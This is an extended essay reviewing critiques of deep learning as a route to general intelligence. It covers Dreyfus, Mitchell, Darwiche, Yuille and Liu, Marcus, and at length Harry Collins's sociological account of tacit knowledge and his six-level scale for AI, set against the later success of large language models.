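Dreyfus also thought the history of the field supported him. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes his early paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which found a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He saw signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving. Computers have since become very good at all four, but this took decades and mostly required methods quite unlike those he was criticising, so the optimists of the 1960s were hardly right either.

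Melanie Mitchell gave newer examples of the fallacy in 2021, noting that people had hailed Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's LLM GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Like Dreyfus, she expects the obstacle to be common sense. By this she means the basic grasp of space, time, causes, objects and other agents that infants have, along with the ability to form abstract concepts and draw analogies. She wrote that nobody yet knew how to capture these in a machine.

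GPT-3 was a poor example for her argument. Two days after *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* appeared, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in an online discussion of the paper that, given the importance of few-shot learning, it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. A user could type a few examples of a new task, such as turning casual sentences into formal ones, followed by a new case, and the model would often complete it correctly with no change to its weights. While a chess program that improves gets better only at chess, few-shot learning is a limited form of the ability to take on unfamiliar problems. A system that gets better at it is therefore making progress towards general intelligence, even if it still has far to go.

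Ngo agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, like the computer game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he wrote that if Go proved easier for machines than a party game like charades, as Mitchell had noted, people should be open to the possibility that mathematics and physics are easy too. Another commenter, Bill Benzon, objected that chess and Go have a finite board and a finite number of moves, while mathematics is open-ended. LLMs have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so Ngo was right to keep the possibility open.

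A post on the forum LessWrong, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, adds that a method can transfer to new tasks even if the finished program cannot. DeepMind went quickly from AlphaGo, which played only Go, to MuZero, which learned several board games and dozens of Atari video games with related techniques. The reviewer still accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, because researchers tune their work to particular tasks, which makes the results look more general than they are. Both points seem right. The fallacy remains a good objection to the claim about tasks, but the claim about method depends on whether the method transfers, which researchers can learn only by trying it on other tasks.

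### Recognising a dog in a hat

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives a reason why success in perception might not carry over to general intelligence. His paper *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) compares two ways a computer could find the dog and the hat in a photograph. A model-based system reasons from knowledge about dogs and hats, using logic and probability. A function-based system treats the pixels as inputs and the labels as outputs, and fits a function to many examples, much as a physics student fits a curve to measurements. The function has vastly more inputs than the student's curve, but once the computer has fitted it, finding the dog takes one quick calculation and no reasoning.

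The success of the function-based approach surprised most AI researchers, although they had known for decades that a large enough network can represent any relation between inputs and outputs. Any behaviour, intelligent or not, is also a function from what an agent senses to what it does. According to Darwiche, nobody knew which of these functions are simple enough to fit into a network of practical size, and which of those a computer can learn from the available data. Recognising objects in some kinds of photograph turned out to meet both conditions, as did certain tasks in speech and language. Darwiche concludes that the results reveal more about the tasks than about neural networks. Some abilities that people associate with thought are simpler than they had supposed, but this is no evidence that the others are simple.

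Looser standards also helped. Researchers at first measured how far machine translation fell short of 100% accuracy, because governments wanted it for intelligence work, where a mistake could cause a political crisis. By 2017 people used it almost entirely on the web, where a translation that gives the sense of a page is better than none, so the relevant measure became how far it was above 0%. Similarly, a telephone system that misheard a caller could pass the call to a person, and an image search for cats did no harm by returning a dog.

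This was a fair description of the products of 2017, but standards can rise again. Darwiche himself suggested a stricter test, the Allen AI Science Challenge, which asks multiple-choice science questions at middle-school level. He asked whether deep learning could do as well as a competent pupil. LLMs now answer far harder questions.

The paper's title refers to a comparison with animals. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on cause and effect, remarked that eagles and snakes have better vision than any system built in a laboratory, but cannot build a telescope. Darwiche adds that cats navigate better than self-driving cars, that dogs recognise speech and that African grey parrots imitate it. None of these animals has human intelligence, so he questions whether a machine that can do the same things should be credited with human-level intelligence.

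The comparison is close to decisive evidence against the claim about tasks, because eagles have had excellent eyesight for millions of years without coming any closer to inventing telescopes. It is much weaker evidence against the claim about method. Cats and people both learn from experience with brains made of similar cells. The difference between them might come from brain size, language, or some mechanism that cats lack, and only the last would count against deep learning.

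Some people pointed out to Darwiche that no animal can play Go, whereas AlphaGo had beaten a world champion in 2016. He replied that AlphaGo combines neural networks with search through possible moves, learning from play against itself, and other techniques that go back at least fifty years. DeepMind did not build it by fitting a single function from board positions to moves, and Darwiche did not know whether a good enough function for Go would be small enough to learn. He saw AlphaGo as a fine example of what functions and models can achieve together. His description is accurate, but it also means that a system built around deep learning can do something no animal does if it can also look ahead.

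### Models that reason before they answer

Darwiche uses a balloon to illustrate what a function lacks. Blowing air into the balloon raises a lever that rests on top of it. With enough measurements, a program can learn a function that predicts the lever's height from the amount of air. The program cannot work out what would happen if someone pinched the balloon, because the function contains no information about the mechanism. Pearl makes the same point with a map and a list of left and right turns. Either will get a driver to the destination, but if a road is closed, only the map helps the driver find another route. Someone could add instructions for every combination of closures to the list, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable, exceeding a billion for thirty roads.

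This objection works best against a program that computes its answer in one pass, as an image classifier does. Many current LLMs instead write out their reasoning, sometimes thousands of words of it, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next pass through the network, so the model can work out an intermediate result, use it later, and go back to correct a mistake. A procedure of this kind can deal with far more cases than any list could hold. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need nearly 10<sup>20</sup> entries, but a child who knows the multiplication tables and long multiplication can work out any one of them.

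Darwiche could reply that every step is still a fitted function, and that a long series of such steps does not add up to reasoning. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes a similar, influential critique, which holds that LLMs are "mere pattern matchers" and cannot reason, plan or combine what they know in new ways. It quotes Yann LeCun's view that today's AI systems "are all forms of System 1", the psychologists' term for fast, automatic thinking. The paper itself accepts learned patterns as an ingredient of general intelligence, but holds that they need a further layer to coordinate them.

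Calling an LLM a function tells us little, because on Darwiche's own account any behaviour can count as one. It is more informative to test whether the system copes when a road is closed or the balloon is pinched. A system can also fit functions and have a model at the same time. MuZero trains a network to predict the consequences of its moves and then searches through those predictions, so it gets its model by fitting functions.

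Darwiche accepted that engineers might one day learn a function as complex as the one for Go purely from data, but he remembered the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules that engineers had worked out with specialists. People claimed that some of these systems were better than doctors at diagnosis, and the field slumped when their limits became clear. In 2017 he thought that neural networks had not been progressing long enough to show how far they would go. Their progress has now continued for almost another decade and spread to many more tasks. His distinction still explains why a good image classifier is not the beginning of a reasoner, but it is no longer a strong argument against the claim about method, because the same kind of training now produces systems that take more than one pass to answer.

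### More pictures than anyone can collect

Vision itself may be too varied for deep learning to master. Yuille and Liu (2018) argue in *Deep Nets* that the number of possible pictures grows so fast that no collection of examples can represent them, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. If a table has five places, each holding one of 100 kinds of object turned in one of 100 ways, then each place has 10,000 possibilities and the whole table has 10,000<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>. Ten kinds of lighting raise this to 10<sup>21</sup>, and the objects can also hide parts of one another.

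Yuille and Liu get an even larger number from a single object. A simple graphics program for drawing it has 13 settings, including camera position, lighting and texture. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 10<sup>39</sup> different images. A person who takes in 30 images a second sees about 10<sup>9</sup> in a year, and the ImageNet training set was far smaller than that.

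The problem affects testing as much as training. Researchers normally train a network on one random sample of pictures and test it on another, which works if the samples are representative. With so many possible pictures, the samples cannot be representative, and both will lack rare cases. Yuille and Liu point out that the data for training self-driving cars hardly ever include a baby sitting in the road. They regard networks' mistakes with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds as early signs of this problem. They expect less trouble where the scene varies little, as in medical scans, where the pancreas is always close to the duodenum.

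People see only about a billion images a year and cope well, so there must be some way around the combinatorial explosion. Yuille and Liu think part of the answer is compositional models, which represent an object as parts combined according to rules, much as a sentence is words combined according to grammar. A system that has learned the parts and the rules can interpret new combinations of them. Yuille and Liu report that such models did far better than ordinary deep networks on CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to block bots. They concede that compositional models are hard to train, because the system has to learn both the parts and the rules, and researchers disagree about what the rules should look like.

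The argument counts against deep networks only if they store templates and interpolate between them, as Yuille and Liu suspect. A network that had to learn each combination separately would need 10<sup>39</sup> pictures of the object. If it could learn the effect of each setting on its own, it would have only 13,000 values to learn about (1,000 for each of 13 settings). Convolution, which reuses the same weights across a picture, already does something like this for position. Yuille and Liu call it an open issue whether networks can learn to separate other properties in the same way. The evidence from language suggests that they can, at least to some extent, because no collection could cover every possible sentence, but LLMs respond sensibly to ones that nobody has written before.

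Yuille and Liu limited their argument to deep networks "in their current forms". They mention that people often assured them that deep networks could never do something when they already knew that the networks could. Their argument is still a good reason not to infer from a high score that a network can handle every input, which weakens the claim about tasks. Its force against the claim about method always depended on how networks generalise, and LLMs have made it less likely that they generalise poorly.

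### Marcus's list of missing abilities

Gary Marcus's 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, the most comprehensive critique of the period, lists ten concerns, starting with the amount of data that networks need. To illustrate this concern, Marcus invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can say at once whether a friend has a schmister. He wrote that deep learning had no way to pick up an abstract idea from a definition in words, and that it needed thousands or millions of examples to work at its best.

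Another concern was that networks struggle to apply what they have learned to new situations. A program that had mastered the video game Breakout, in which the player breaks through a wall with a ball, failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle. Marcus took this as evidence that it had no concept of a wall or a paddle. Language programs were also fragile. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen networks on questions about short passages. Inserting a distracting sentence reduced their average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Marcus also complained that networks treated sentences as strings of words and had no natural way to represent a clause inside another clause.

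Much of this was true of the networks of 2018. But an LLM today can use the word "schmister" correctly as soon as someone defines it, without retraining, so that limit was not inherent to deep learning. The complaint about data has held up better. LLMs gained the ability to learn from a definition by training on trillions of words, whereas Marcus cites experiments in which seven-month-old infants learned abstract rules in two minutes. Marcus suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and concluded that general intelligence would need other techniques as well. Deep learning did not hit a wall in the years that followed, but it could still need other techniques to reach general intelligence.

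In 2019, François Chollet made a broader objection that applies to any score. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises it, benchmarks measure skill, and enough training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason. As evidence on the other side, the paper cites *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Bubeck and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved novel tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. The disagreement is about how novel those tasks were, which is hard to establish for a system trained on so much text. ImageNet's task was clearly not novel, because the contest provided over a thousand training pictures for the average category. Chollet's objection therefore applies in full to the scores that started the dispute.

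### Whether perception is the easy part

People who distinguish perception from reasoning do not always agree on which is harder. Darwiche ranks vision with the abilities of animals. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* quotes Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who dismissed as uninteresting anything the mind does in under a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. Sutskever's argument from quick recognition starts from the same processes that Simon dismissed.

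Mitchell thinks Simon was wrong about this. People hardly notice the work involved in seeing, walking or holding a conversation, so they underestimate it. She quotes Moravec, who called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and held that it works only because it is supported by a much older and more powerful knowledge of sensing and moving. On this view perception is a different kind of problem, but it is also the larger part of intelligence, so progress there should count for more, which supports the claim about ingredients. Early LLMs could neither see nor move, so they are evidence against the strong version of this view, as they were against LeCun's and Li's. But they learned from text by people who could do both, and may have acquired some of that older knowledge from it.

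Mitchell goes further and argues that human thought depends on having a body. She cites psychological research suggesting that people base even abstract concepts on perception, action and emotion. Ngo found this idea vague. He replied that if concepts have to combine several senses, OpenAI's CLIP network, which was trained on captioned pictures, already combines pictures with words. If thought has to involve perception and action, he added, programs that learn by trial and error have both. His examples show that a network can meet these requirements as Mitchell words them, but not that it has concepts like a person's.

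None of these arguments refutes the modest claim that general intelligence needs perception as one of its ingredients. Eagles show only that good eyesight is not enough. The comparison with animals also leaves out that people, unlike eagles, have a society that teaches them to build tools such as telescopes.

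## The sociological case that intelligence belongs to groups

The sociologist Harry Collins holds that human intelligence is a property of societies, and that most of what a brain does is extract knowledge from the groups around it. He came to this view by studying physicists who were trying to build a new kind of laser. If he is right, researchers who study only brains and networks leave out most of what they want to explain.

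### A laser that nobody could build from instructions

In a gas laser, an electric current gives energy to a gas. Higher pressure allows more power, but it also makes the current jump across in an arc instead of spreading evenly. The TEA laser (short for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure") avoids this by sending the current across the laser in pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. That year Collins needed a subject for his master's thesis at the University of Essex. According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he wandered around the university's laboratories and ended up writing about a group trying to copy a new type of laser.

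In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached seven British laboratories. Someone who had already built one of the simpler models could build another in a few days. The inventors had published articles about the laser and welcomed visitors, but Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or taken on people from a laboratory with a working laser, and contact with a go-between who had never built one did not help.

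Personal contact did not guarantee success either. One group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Part of the trouble was that the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. But a third laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and a fourth built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

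Other details did matter, although nobody had pointed them out. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes the laser's capacitor, a component about the size of a car battery that stores the charge for each pulse. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench and run a lead up to the top electrode. But a long lead has high inductance, so it resists rapid changes in current, and the laser fails. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short, so their lasers had a chance of working even if the builders had never thought about inductance.

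Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without stating it and sometimes cannot fully state it. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Collins found a second example in measurements of how well sapphire vibrates. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that Western laboratories first repeated a Russian result in 1999, about 20 years after the original work, and attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. The problem also arises outside physics. *Replication after Collins*, a study of psychologists who repeat earlier experiments, describes how the work forces them to think about the role of skill and experience.

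The laser study does not show that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". Collins also mentioned a later article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and he did not rule out that someone might succeed from print alone. To say anything about machines, he had to separate knowledge people happen not to state from knowledge they cannot state.

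### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins made this distinction in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he admits that he had conflated three kinds of tacit knowledge in all his earlier writings.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could always put into words, at least a piece at a time. It may go unspoken because people are keeping it secret or because they don't realise what a learner needs to be told. Much of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind, so the TEA laser is a good introduction to tacit knowledge but poor evidence that machines cannot acquire it.

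Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how. But scientists can work out the mechanics, and engineers can build a machine that balances, so Collins counts this knowledge as explicable in principle too.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, changes with it, and is acquired only by taking part in it. Chicago Reference describes cycling as a mixture of somatic and collective tacit knowledge. Balance is somatic, but riding in traffic also requires a sense of who will give way to whom, which differs between countries. Martial arts are also a mixture. A fighter could beat an opponent by hitting them over the head with a baseball bat, but other fighters would not accept this as a win, and their standards are collective.

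Collins argues that only collective tacit knowledge is out of reach for machines, "as far as we can foresee". Engineers can program whatever someone can spell out, and can imitate a bodily skill once they understand its physics. But nobody knows how to spell out everything a group knows about when a rule applies, when to bend it and when to ignore it. Collins says that some genius may explain the social scientifically tomorrow.

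The argument is strong against programs that consist of written rules, but much weaker against deep learning, which does not require anyone to spell out the knowledge. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry applied Collins's scheme to medicine and argued that no machine could reliably identify a rash that kept changing its shape, place and colour, and that doing so would probably take a person with collective tacit knowledge. Neural networks have since learned to recognise many skin diseases from photographs in which all three vary. The networks learned from doctors' labels, so the doctors did not have to write down how they tell a rash from a bruise. This does not refute Collins's view that the knowledge comes from a group, but it shows that a machine can acquire some of a group's unstated knowledge.

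### The salute and the greeting

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch described the same boundary in terms of actions. A soldier can salute correctly by making the same movement every time. Collins and Kusch call such actions mimeomorphic, and a machine can perform them by copying the movement. Greeting someone is polimorphic, meaning that the right behaviour changes with the social setting. A greeting that suits a close friend would be wrong for a judge in court, and someone who used the same greeting everywhere would eventually seem to be joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

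Even arithmetic can be partly polimorphic. Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, gives the example of converting a height of 69 inches into centimetres. A calculator multiplies by 2.54 and displays 175.26. But a person's height varies by more than a tenth of a millimetre from one breath to the next, so someone who knows what the number is for will write 175. Collins calls this kind of correction repair. People constantly repair one another's mumbled or incomplete sentences. They also repair the output of machines without noticing, so they credit the calculator with a skill that is partly their own.

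Collins calls what the calculator lacks "socialness". In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) repeats a 1998 definition of it as "the capacity to attain social fluency in one or more cultures". Socialness is thus a capacity to learn rather than a stock of knowledge. A newborn baby has it before knowing anything about any culture, while a cat does not have it even if it grows up in the same house with just as much attention.

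### Groups within groups

Collins compares society to a cauliflower, in which each floret consists of smaller florets. A country's society includes scientists, who include physicists, who include specialists in gravitational waves. Members of each group share tacit knowledge that newcomers have to acquire. People who merely share a trait, such as brown hair, are not a group in this sense. Someone could easily pass as brown-haired by lying, but passing as a physicist is much harder when a physicist is asking the questions.

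Collins describes a person as a molecule whose atoms are the groups that have socialised them, and divides socialisation into three stages. Primary socialisation happens in the family, where a child learns to speak and acquires basic moral ideas. Secondary socialisation happens mostly at school and includes learning to read and write. Tertiary socialisation happens in higher education or an apprenticeship, where a person learns the language and skills of a specialist group.

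This model also changes the account of perception. Collins accepts, for the sake of argument, Ray Kurzweil's theory that the brain is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. But he told Richards, in an interview for the British computing society BCS, that the theory leaves out a top layer made up of the neurons in the brains of everyone else in a person's groups. A child gets the idea of a cricket bat from living among people who play cricket. In a society without cricket, a child with the same eyes and brain would see only a piece of wood.

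Collins therefore disagrees with the critics who separate perception from thought, because he thinks seeing already depends on what a group knows. ImageNet supports this, since many of its categories are dog breeds, and people created both the breeds and their names. A network that learns to tell them apart has learned something about human society, though only a tiny part of it.

The evidence that intelligence itself belongs to the group is less direct. Collins points out that feral children, who grow up without human company, do not develop normal human abilities. This shows that a human brain needs a society to develop, but not that the resulting intelligence is located in the society rather than in the brain. The weaker conclusion may still be enough for the dispute about machines. If the content of human intelligence comes from groups, a machine has to get it from groups too, and the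 practical problem is how it can do so.

### Patterns that people put into the data

Collins distinguishes three ways for a deep learning network to learn. In the first, people give it the right answers, as in the hot dog program. In the second, it finds recurring kinds of things in nature without guidance. In the third, which he calls implicit supervision, the network finds patterns without help, but people put those patterns into the data.

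For example, a network that receives unlabeled handwritten digits can eventually sort them into ten classes without being told that there are ten. Those classes exist only because people write numbers with ten digits. Text contains far more of this kind of human-made structure. An LLM that learns to predict the next word is learning the spelling, grammar and habits of thought of the people who wrote its training data. The network that placed "Paris" in the same relation to "France" as "Rome" to "Italy" had learned a little geography in this way.

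Alan Blackwell, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Collins quotes, is harsher about how image classifiers are trained. Thousands of people earn pennies for labelling pictures, and developers then measure the network by how well it agrees with them. Its performance "appears human because it is human", and Blackwell calls the AI industry a "subjectivity factory" that replays people's judgements and presents them as objective. This is a fair description of ImageNet, where an error meant a disagreement with the label, but it does not cover every success of deep learning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, started with only the rules and became stronger than any person by playing against itself.

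Implicit supervision does not separate machines from people, because children also learn from patterns that other people have put into the world. If anything, it explains how a group's tacit knowledge could reach a machine. Collins accepts this. In 2021 he described the racism and sexism that networks pick up from the internet as a triumph for deep learning, because it shows that networks can be socialised, even if what they absorb reflects badly on the society. He disagrees with the optimists about how far this capacity goes.

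### Six levels of artificial intelligence

Collins (2018), in *Artifictional Intelligence*, proposed a scale for measuring progress. He explained the levels again in his 2021 paper.

| Level | Collins's name | What a machine at this level does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Controls things such as washing machines and power stations |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Does a job that a person once did, while people repair its mistakes |
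| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Repairs people's broken communication as well as they repair its own |
| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | Does what Level III does, by the same kind of process as people |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Develops new human-like cultures together with other machines |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | Belongs to a culture that people might not understand |

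There is no sharp line between Levels I and II. A thermostat is at the bottom of Level I, and voice assistants like Siri and Alexa are at the top of Level II. Collins cares most about the step from Level II to Level III. A Level III machine would understand social settings as well as people do, and could learn the ways of any group it talked with. It would also pass a demanding Turing test, a long conversation in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person by asking questions that depend on context.

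Collins illustrates the gap with AlphaZero, which could beat anyone in the world at chess but had no information about anything outside the game. A human opponent in April 2020 would have made small talk about the coronavirus before the first move.

When Richards asked which level AI would reach, Collins answered that it would not "even get to level 3 by the current means". In 2021 he thought AI was near the upper edge of Level II but still far from Level III. Level IV raises the further philosophical problem of when two processes count as the same. Level V would probably require human-like bodies, because a group cannot invent and keep up a sport like tennis if none of its members can hold a racket. Collins thought it might be wise not to try for Level V, in case the machines' culture turned out to be violent.

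The scale is useful because it commits Collins to a target. He wrote that if a machine reached Level III, he would be delighted and ready to say that someone had simulated human intelligence. LLMs have since made the gap look much smaller than it did in 2021. They can make sense of misspelled and half-finished messages, which Siri and Alexa could not do, and the ability to repair such messages was his main example of what Level II lacks. It is harder to establish whether LLMs do this as well as people in every setting, which is what the demanding Turing test is meant to determine.

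### A reader without a childhood

By 2024 Collins had a more specific objection to LLMs, which was that they miss the first stage of socialisation and most of the second. A child learns to speak and acquires a basic sense of right and wrong years before learning to read. An LLM starts with writing, and is then trained on what every group has put on the internet.

Collins suggests that the first stage matters because it is narrow. A parent calls a rattle a rattle every time. If the parent called the same object a dummy one day and a dog the next, the child would never learn to name things, and might never learn that there is a stable world to describe. Collins speculates that this is how children acquire the idea of truth, and that learning to tell the truth is the first step in becoming moral. Scientists at the frontier of research similarly form small groups whose members trust one another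 and are careful about whom they let in.

The internet has no such boundaries. It contains opinions of every kind, and the people with the strangest ones are often the most active. An LLM that calculates probabilities from all of this will write fluent English, because nearly everyone it learns from writes fluently. But Collins argues that it will be unreliable about facts, because the writers disagree about them. He blames this for the fabrications of early chatbots. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it credited him with six books. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one did not seem to exist, and two had altered titles of other people's books.

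Collins uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that LLMs fabricate because they have no consciousness and do not understand what they write. It involves a newborn baby who can miraculously read and who, like an LLM, has access to the whole internet but no family. Collins concludes that the baby, despite being conscious and having a human brain, would still form no stable picture of the world, because nobody had told it what to read or whom to trust. The lack of an upbringing would therefore be a problem even for a conscious machine.

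The thought experiment separates the two explanations, but it relies on the reader agreeing about how the baby would turn out. Collins's own account of fluency gives a reason to doubt his argument. If LLMs write good English because nearly all writers do, they should also be reliable about anything else on which nearly all writers agree, which includes much ordinary knowledge, such as whether dogs have four legs. His argument is more convincing for matters on which people disagree or have written little.

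A simpler explanation for the fabricated books is that an LLM in its first stage of training learns to produce likely text, and a plausible title is more likely than "I don't know." The model might therefore invent titles even if all its training text were true. Carefully selecting that text would then not be enough to stop the fabrications, and developers would also have to train the model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

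### Human feedback as a late upbringing

Developers train LLMs further, and Collins regards this as evidence for his view. For ChatGPT, this included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which trainers rank replies and a second model learns from the rankings which answers to reward. OpenAI also sent tens of thousands of passages to workers in Kenya for labelling, to teach the system to recognise violent or hateful text. When asked about making a bomb, an early version of GPT-4 gave an outline, and the later version refused.

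Collins describes the programmers as "surrogate parents" who belatedly supply parts of an LLM's primary socialisation. A child gradually picks up the values of the surrounding society, but an LLM's upbringing depends on decisions by a few companies, which a new owner could change. This worries Collins more than a superintelligent machine does. He fears that LLMs will socialise people, who will learn from them which groups and values to take seriously.

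He also sees human feedback as a return to good old-fashioned AI, in which people wrote rules for machines by hand. This comparison is less accurate, because the trainers judge examples rather than write a rule for each situation. The network adjusts its weights and applies what it has learned to requests that no trainer has seen, which is closer to how a child learns from praise and correction. Collins accepts that people also keep learning from correction, but says that they already have the basic ideas of truth and consistency to build on. The remaining disagreement is whether a network needs those ideas first or can acquire them late and in a different order.

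### From rules to socialisation

Collins's position has changed a good deal. In *Artificial experts*, Collins (1990) argued that machines are limited because people cannot reproduce in symbols what every community knows. He was criticizing the expert systems of the time, whose hand-written rules were bound to be incomplete and went out of date as society changed.

Neural networks do not need anyone to write the rules, and they can learn new ones from new data. Collins recognised that this changed the argument. In the 2021 paper he took up the Dreyfus brothers' joke about climbing a tree to reach the moon, and wrote that with deep learning "we have taken a low altitude flight in a rocket". This is a notable concession, because the joke was that AI was going in the wrong direction, and a rocket at low altitude only has to go further. In 2024 he wrote that machines were undergoing something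 much closer to human socialisation. By 2026, Collins and Thorne described the success of deep learning and LLMs as, among other things, a triumph for the sociology of knowledge, because neural networks "come much closer to embedding themselves in human societies" than earlier AI did.

The main obstacle has therefore changed since 1990, when nobody could put a group's knowledge into a form that a machine could use. Now the obstacle is that machines lack access to the right groups. Scientists working on a new idea discuss it face to face long before they write much down, and LLMs are not present at those discussions. This obstacle is much less permanent, since people could decide to include LLMs.

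This gives perception a role in the argument. In 2024 Collins wrote that a machine would need a human-like upbringing to acquire a human-like moral sense. Such an upbringing would require it to understand speech and to recognise objects at least as well as a child with a physical disability. He thought both were now within reach of future technology. Two years later he and Thorne judged that AI was on or over the threshold of handling fluent speech.

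Progress in perception would then matter because it helps a machine enter society, which is a version of the claim about ingredients. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li defend a different version. They value perception because it teaches a machine how the physical world works, while Collins values it mainly because it lets a machine join conversations about things that everyone present can see. He thinks that fluency in a group's language without its practical skills, which he calls interactional expertise, can replace a great deal of physical experience. On this view, a machine would not need to see better than a person, and a further fall in the error rate on ImageNet would hardly matter.

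Collins also thinks engineers should build only a shallow foundation of perceptual abilities into machines. Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, by contrast, want to give machines a large store of knowledge about the world before they start learning. In his 2021 paper, Collins agrees that people in different cultures must share some basic perceptual abilities, such as recognising simple shapes. But he argues that a machine with the current outlook of Western science built into it could not learn to see the world as another group does. Richard Sutton reaches much the same conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson*, for a different reason. He thinks the contents of minds are too complicated to write down, while Collins thinks they vary too much from group to group.

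Access alone might not be enough, however. Collins and Thorne stress that human socialisation is structured, with a person learning a little at a time from a few trusted people before joining more specialised groups. They warn that if LLMs learned continually from everything people say, developers would lose any control they have over what the models absorb. They also suggest that researchers could use machines for experiments on socialisation that would be unethical with children.

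### Whether taking part is necessary

*Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, is the most general review of Collins's 2018 book. Baum welcomes a sociologist's view of a field dominated by computer scientists and philosophers, but finds the book poorly connected to current AI research. It contains little about techniques other than deep learning, and about half of its short bibliography consists of Collins's own publications. Baum also thinks that Collins neglects the ethics of AI and overrates language compared with other abilities, such as common sense and motor skills. Collins singles out language because it gives people a culture that animals do not have, but Baum points out that what separates people from animals need not matter for machines.

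Baum agreed at the time that deep learning probably could not master language, though partly for a different reason. Collins had used Google Translate to put a sentence from cricket, "I field at short leg", into other languages and back again. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, which are spoken in countries where cricket is popular. From French it came back as "I plant with short leg". Collins gives a social explanation, that French speakers seldom write about cricket. Baum, an American who does not know what a short leg is, could see that another of the program's attempts was wrong because it had turned the verb "field" into a noun. He concluded that the program lacked a model of grammar, whatever it knew about cricket. If Baum is right, a better model could remove some of the errors that Collins attributes to a lack of social life.

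They differ most over whether a machine has to take part in society. About a decade before the review, Baum and two colleagues had asked experts in artificial general intelligence whether such a system would need a physical robot body, a virtual one, or only a way of exchanging text or speech. Most thought text or speech would probably be enough. Baum suspected they were right but admitted that the matter was hard to settle. The survey is weak evidence by itself, since it records the opinions of people who hoped to build such machines. But LLMs have since learned a great deal from text alone, which fits the experts' expectation better than it fits what Collins expected in 2018.

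Another objection is that only results matter. If a machine does everything a socialised person can do, it makes no difference that it learned in some other way. Collins largely agrees. On his scale, a machine reaches Level III by its performance alone, and whether it works as people do matters only at Level IV. But he denies that a machine without socialisation could match people's results in all situations, including ones nobody has prepared it for. Matching them on a fixed list of tasks would not prove him wrong.

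Collins's standard is also stricter than general intelligence, if that means the ability to handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems. He wants a "social prosthesis", a machine that could take a person's place in society without anyone noticing. A machine could fail this test because it is socially awkward and still be better than any person at physics or law. If so, his theory would be right about human-like intelligence without limiting what machines can do.

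### Critics as a red team

The most serious objection to the theory is that it can explain any success after the event. The University of Gothenburg paper *Artificial Intelligence* compares Collins's views with reported progress in self-driving vehicles and game-playing programs. It criticises him for slipping towards naturalism, treating the line between people and machines as a fact of nature, which is hard to reconcile with his social theory of knowledge. It also criticises him for being unwilling to admit that a machine could absorb anything equivalent to human social experience. His 2024 and 2026 papers largely concede that one could, but they do so by reinterpreting the success of neural networks as a partial success at socialisation, which is the kind of after-the-event explanation that worries critics.

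In 2018 Collins used a translation test to show how little computers understood of the social world. "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small" is hard to translate into French, because "it" takes a different gender depending on whether it refers to the trophy or the suitcase. A program has to know that the suitcase is what is too small. By 2020 GPT-3 could solve about 90% of such puzzles, known as Winograd schemas, while people solve nearly all of them. Collins replied that this made no difference to his argument, because machines still could not handle many similar problems, and he attributed the improvement to ad hoc engineering.

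He had a point, since a single test never captured his whole claim, and a well-known puzzle gets easier for a machine once people have discussed it online. But a test doesn't really test a theory if a machine's failure counts as evidence for the theory and its success does not count against it. Collins and Thorne run the same risk in 2026. They argue that LLMs appear to get cleverer because people write more down, and they expect the models to solve their new puzzle within a year or two for the same reason. Success would refute them only if it came before anyone had written about the puzzle.

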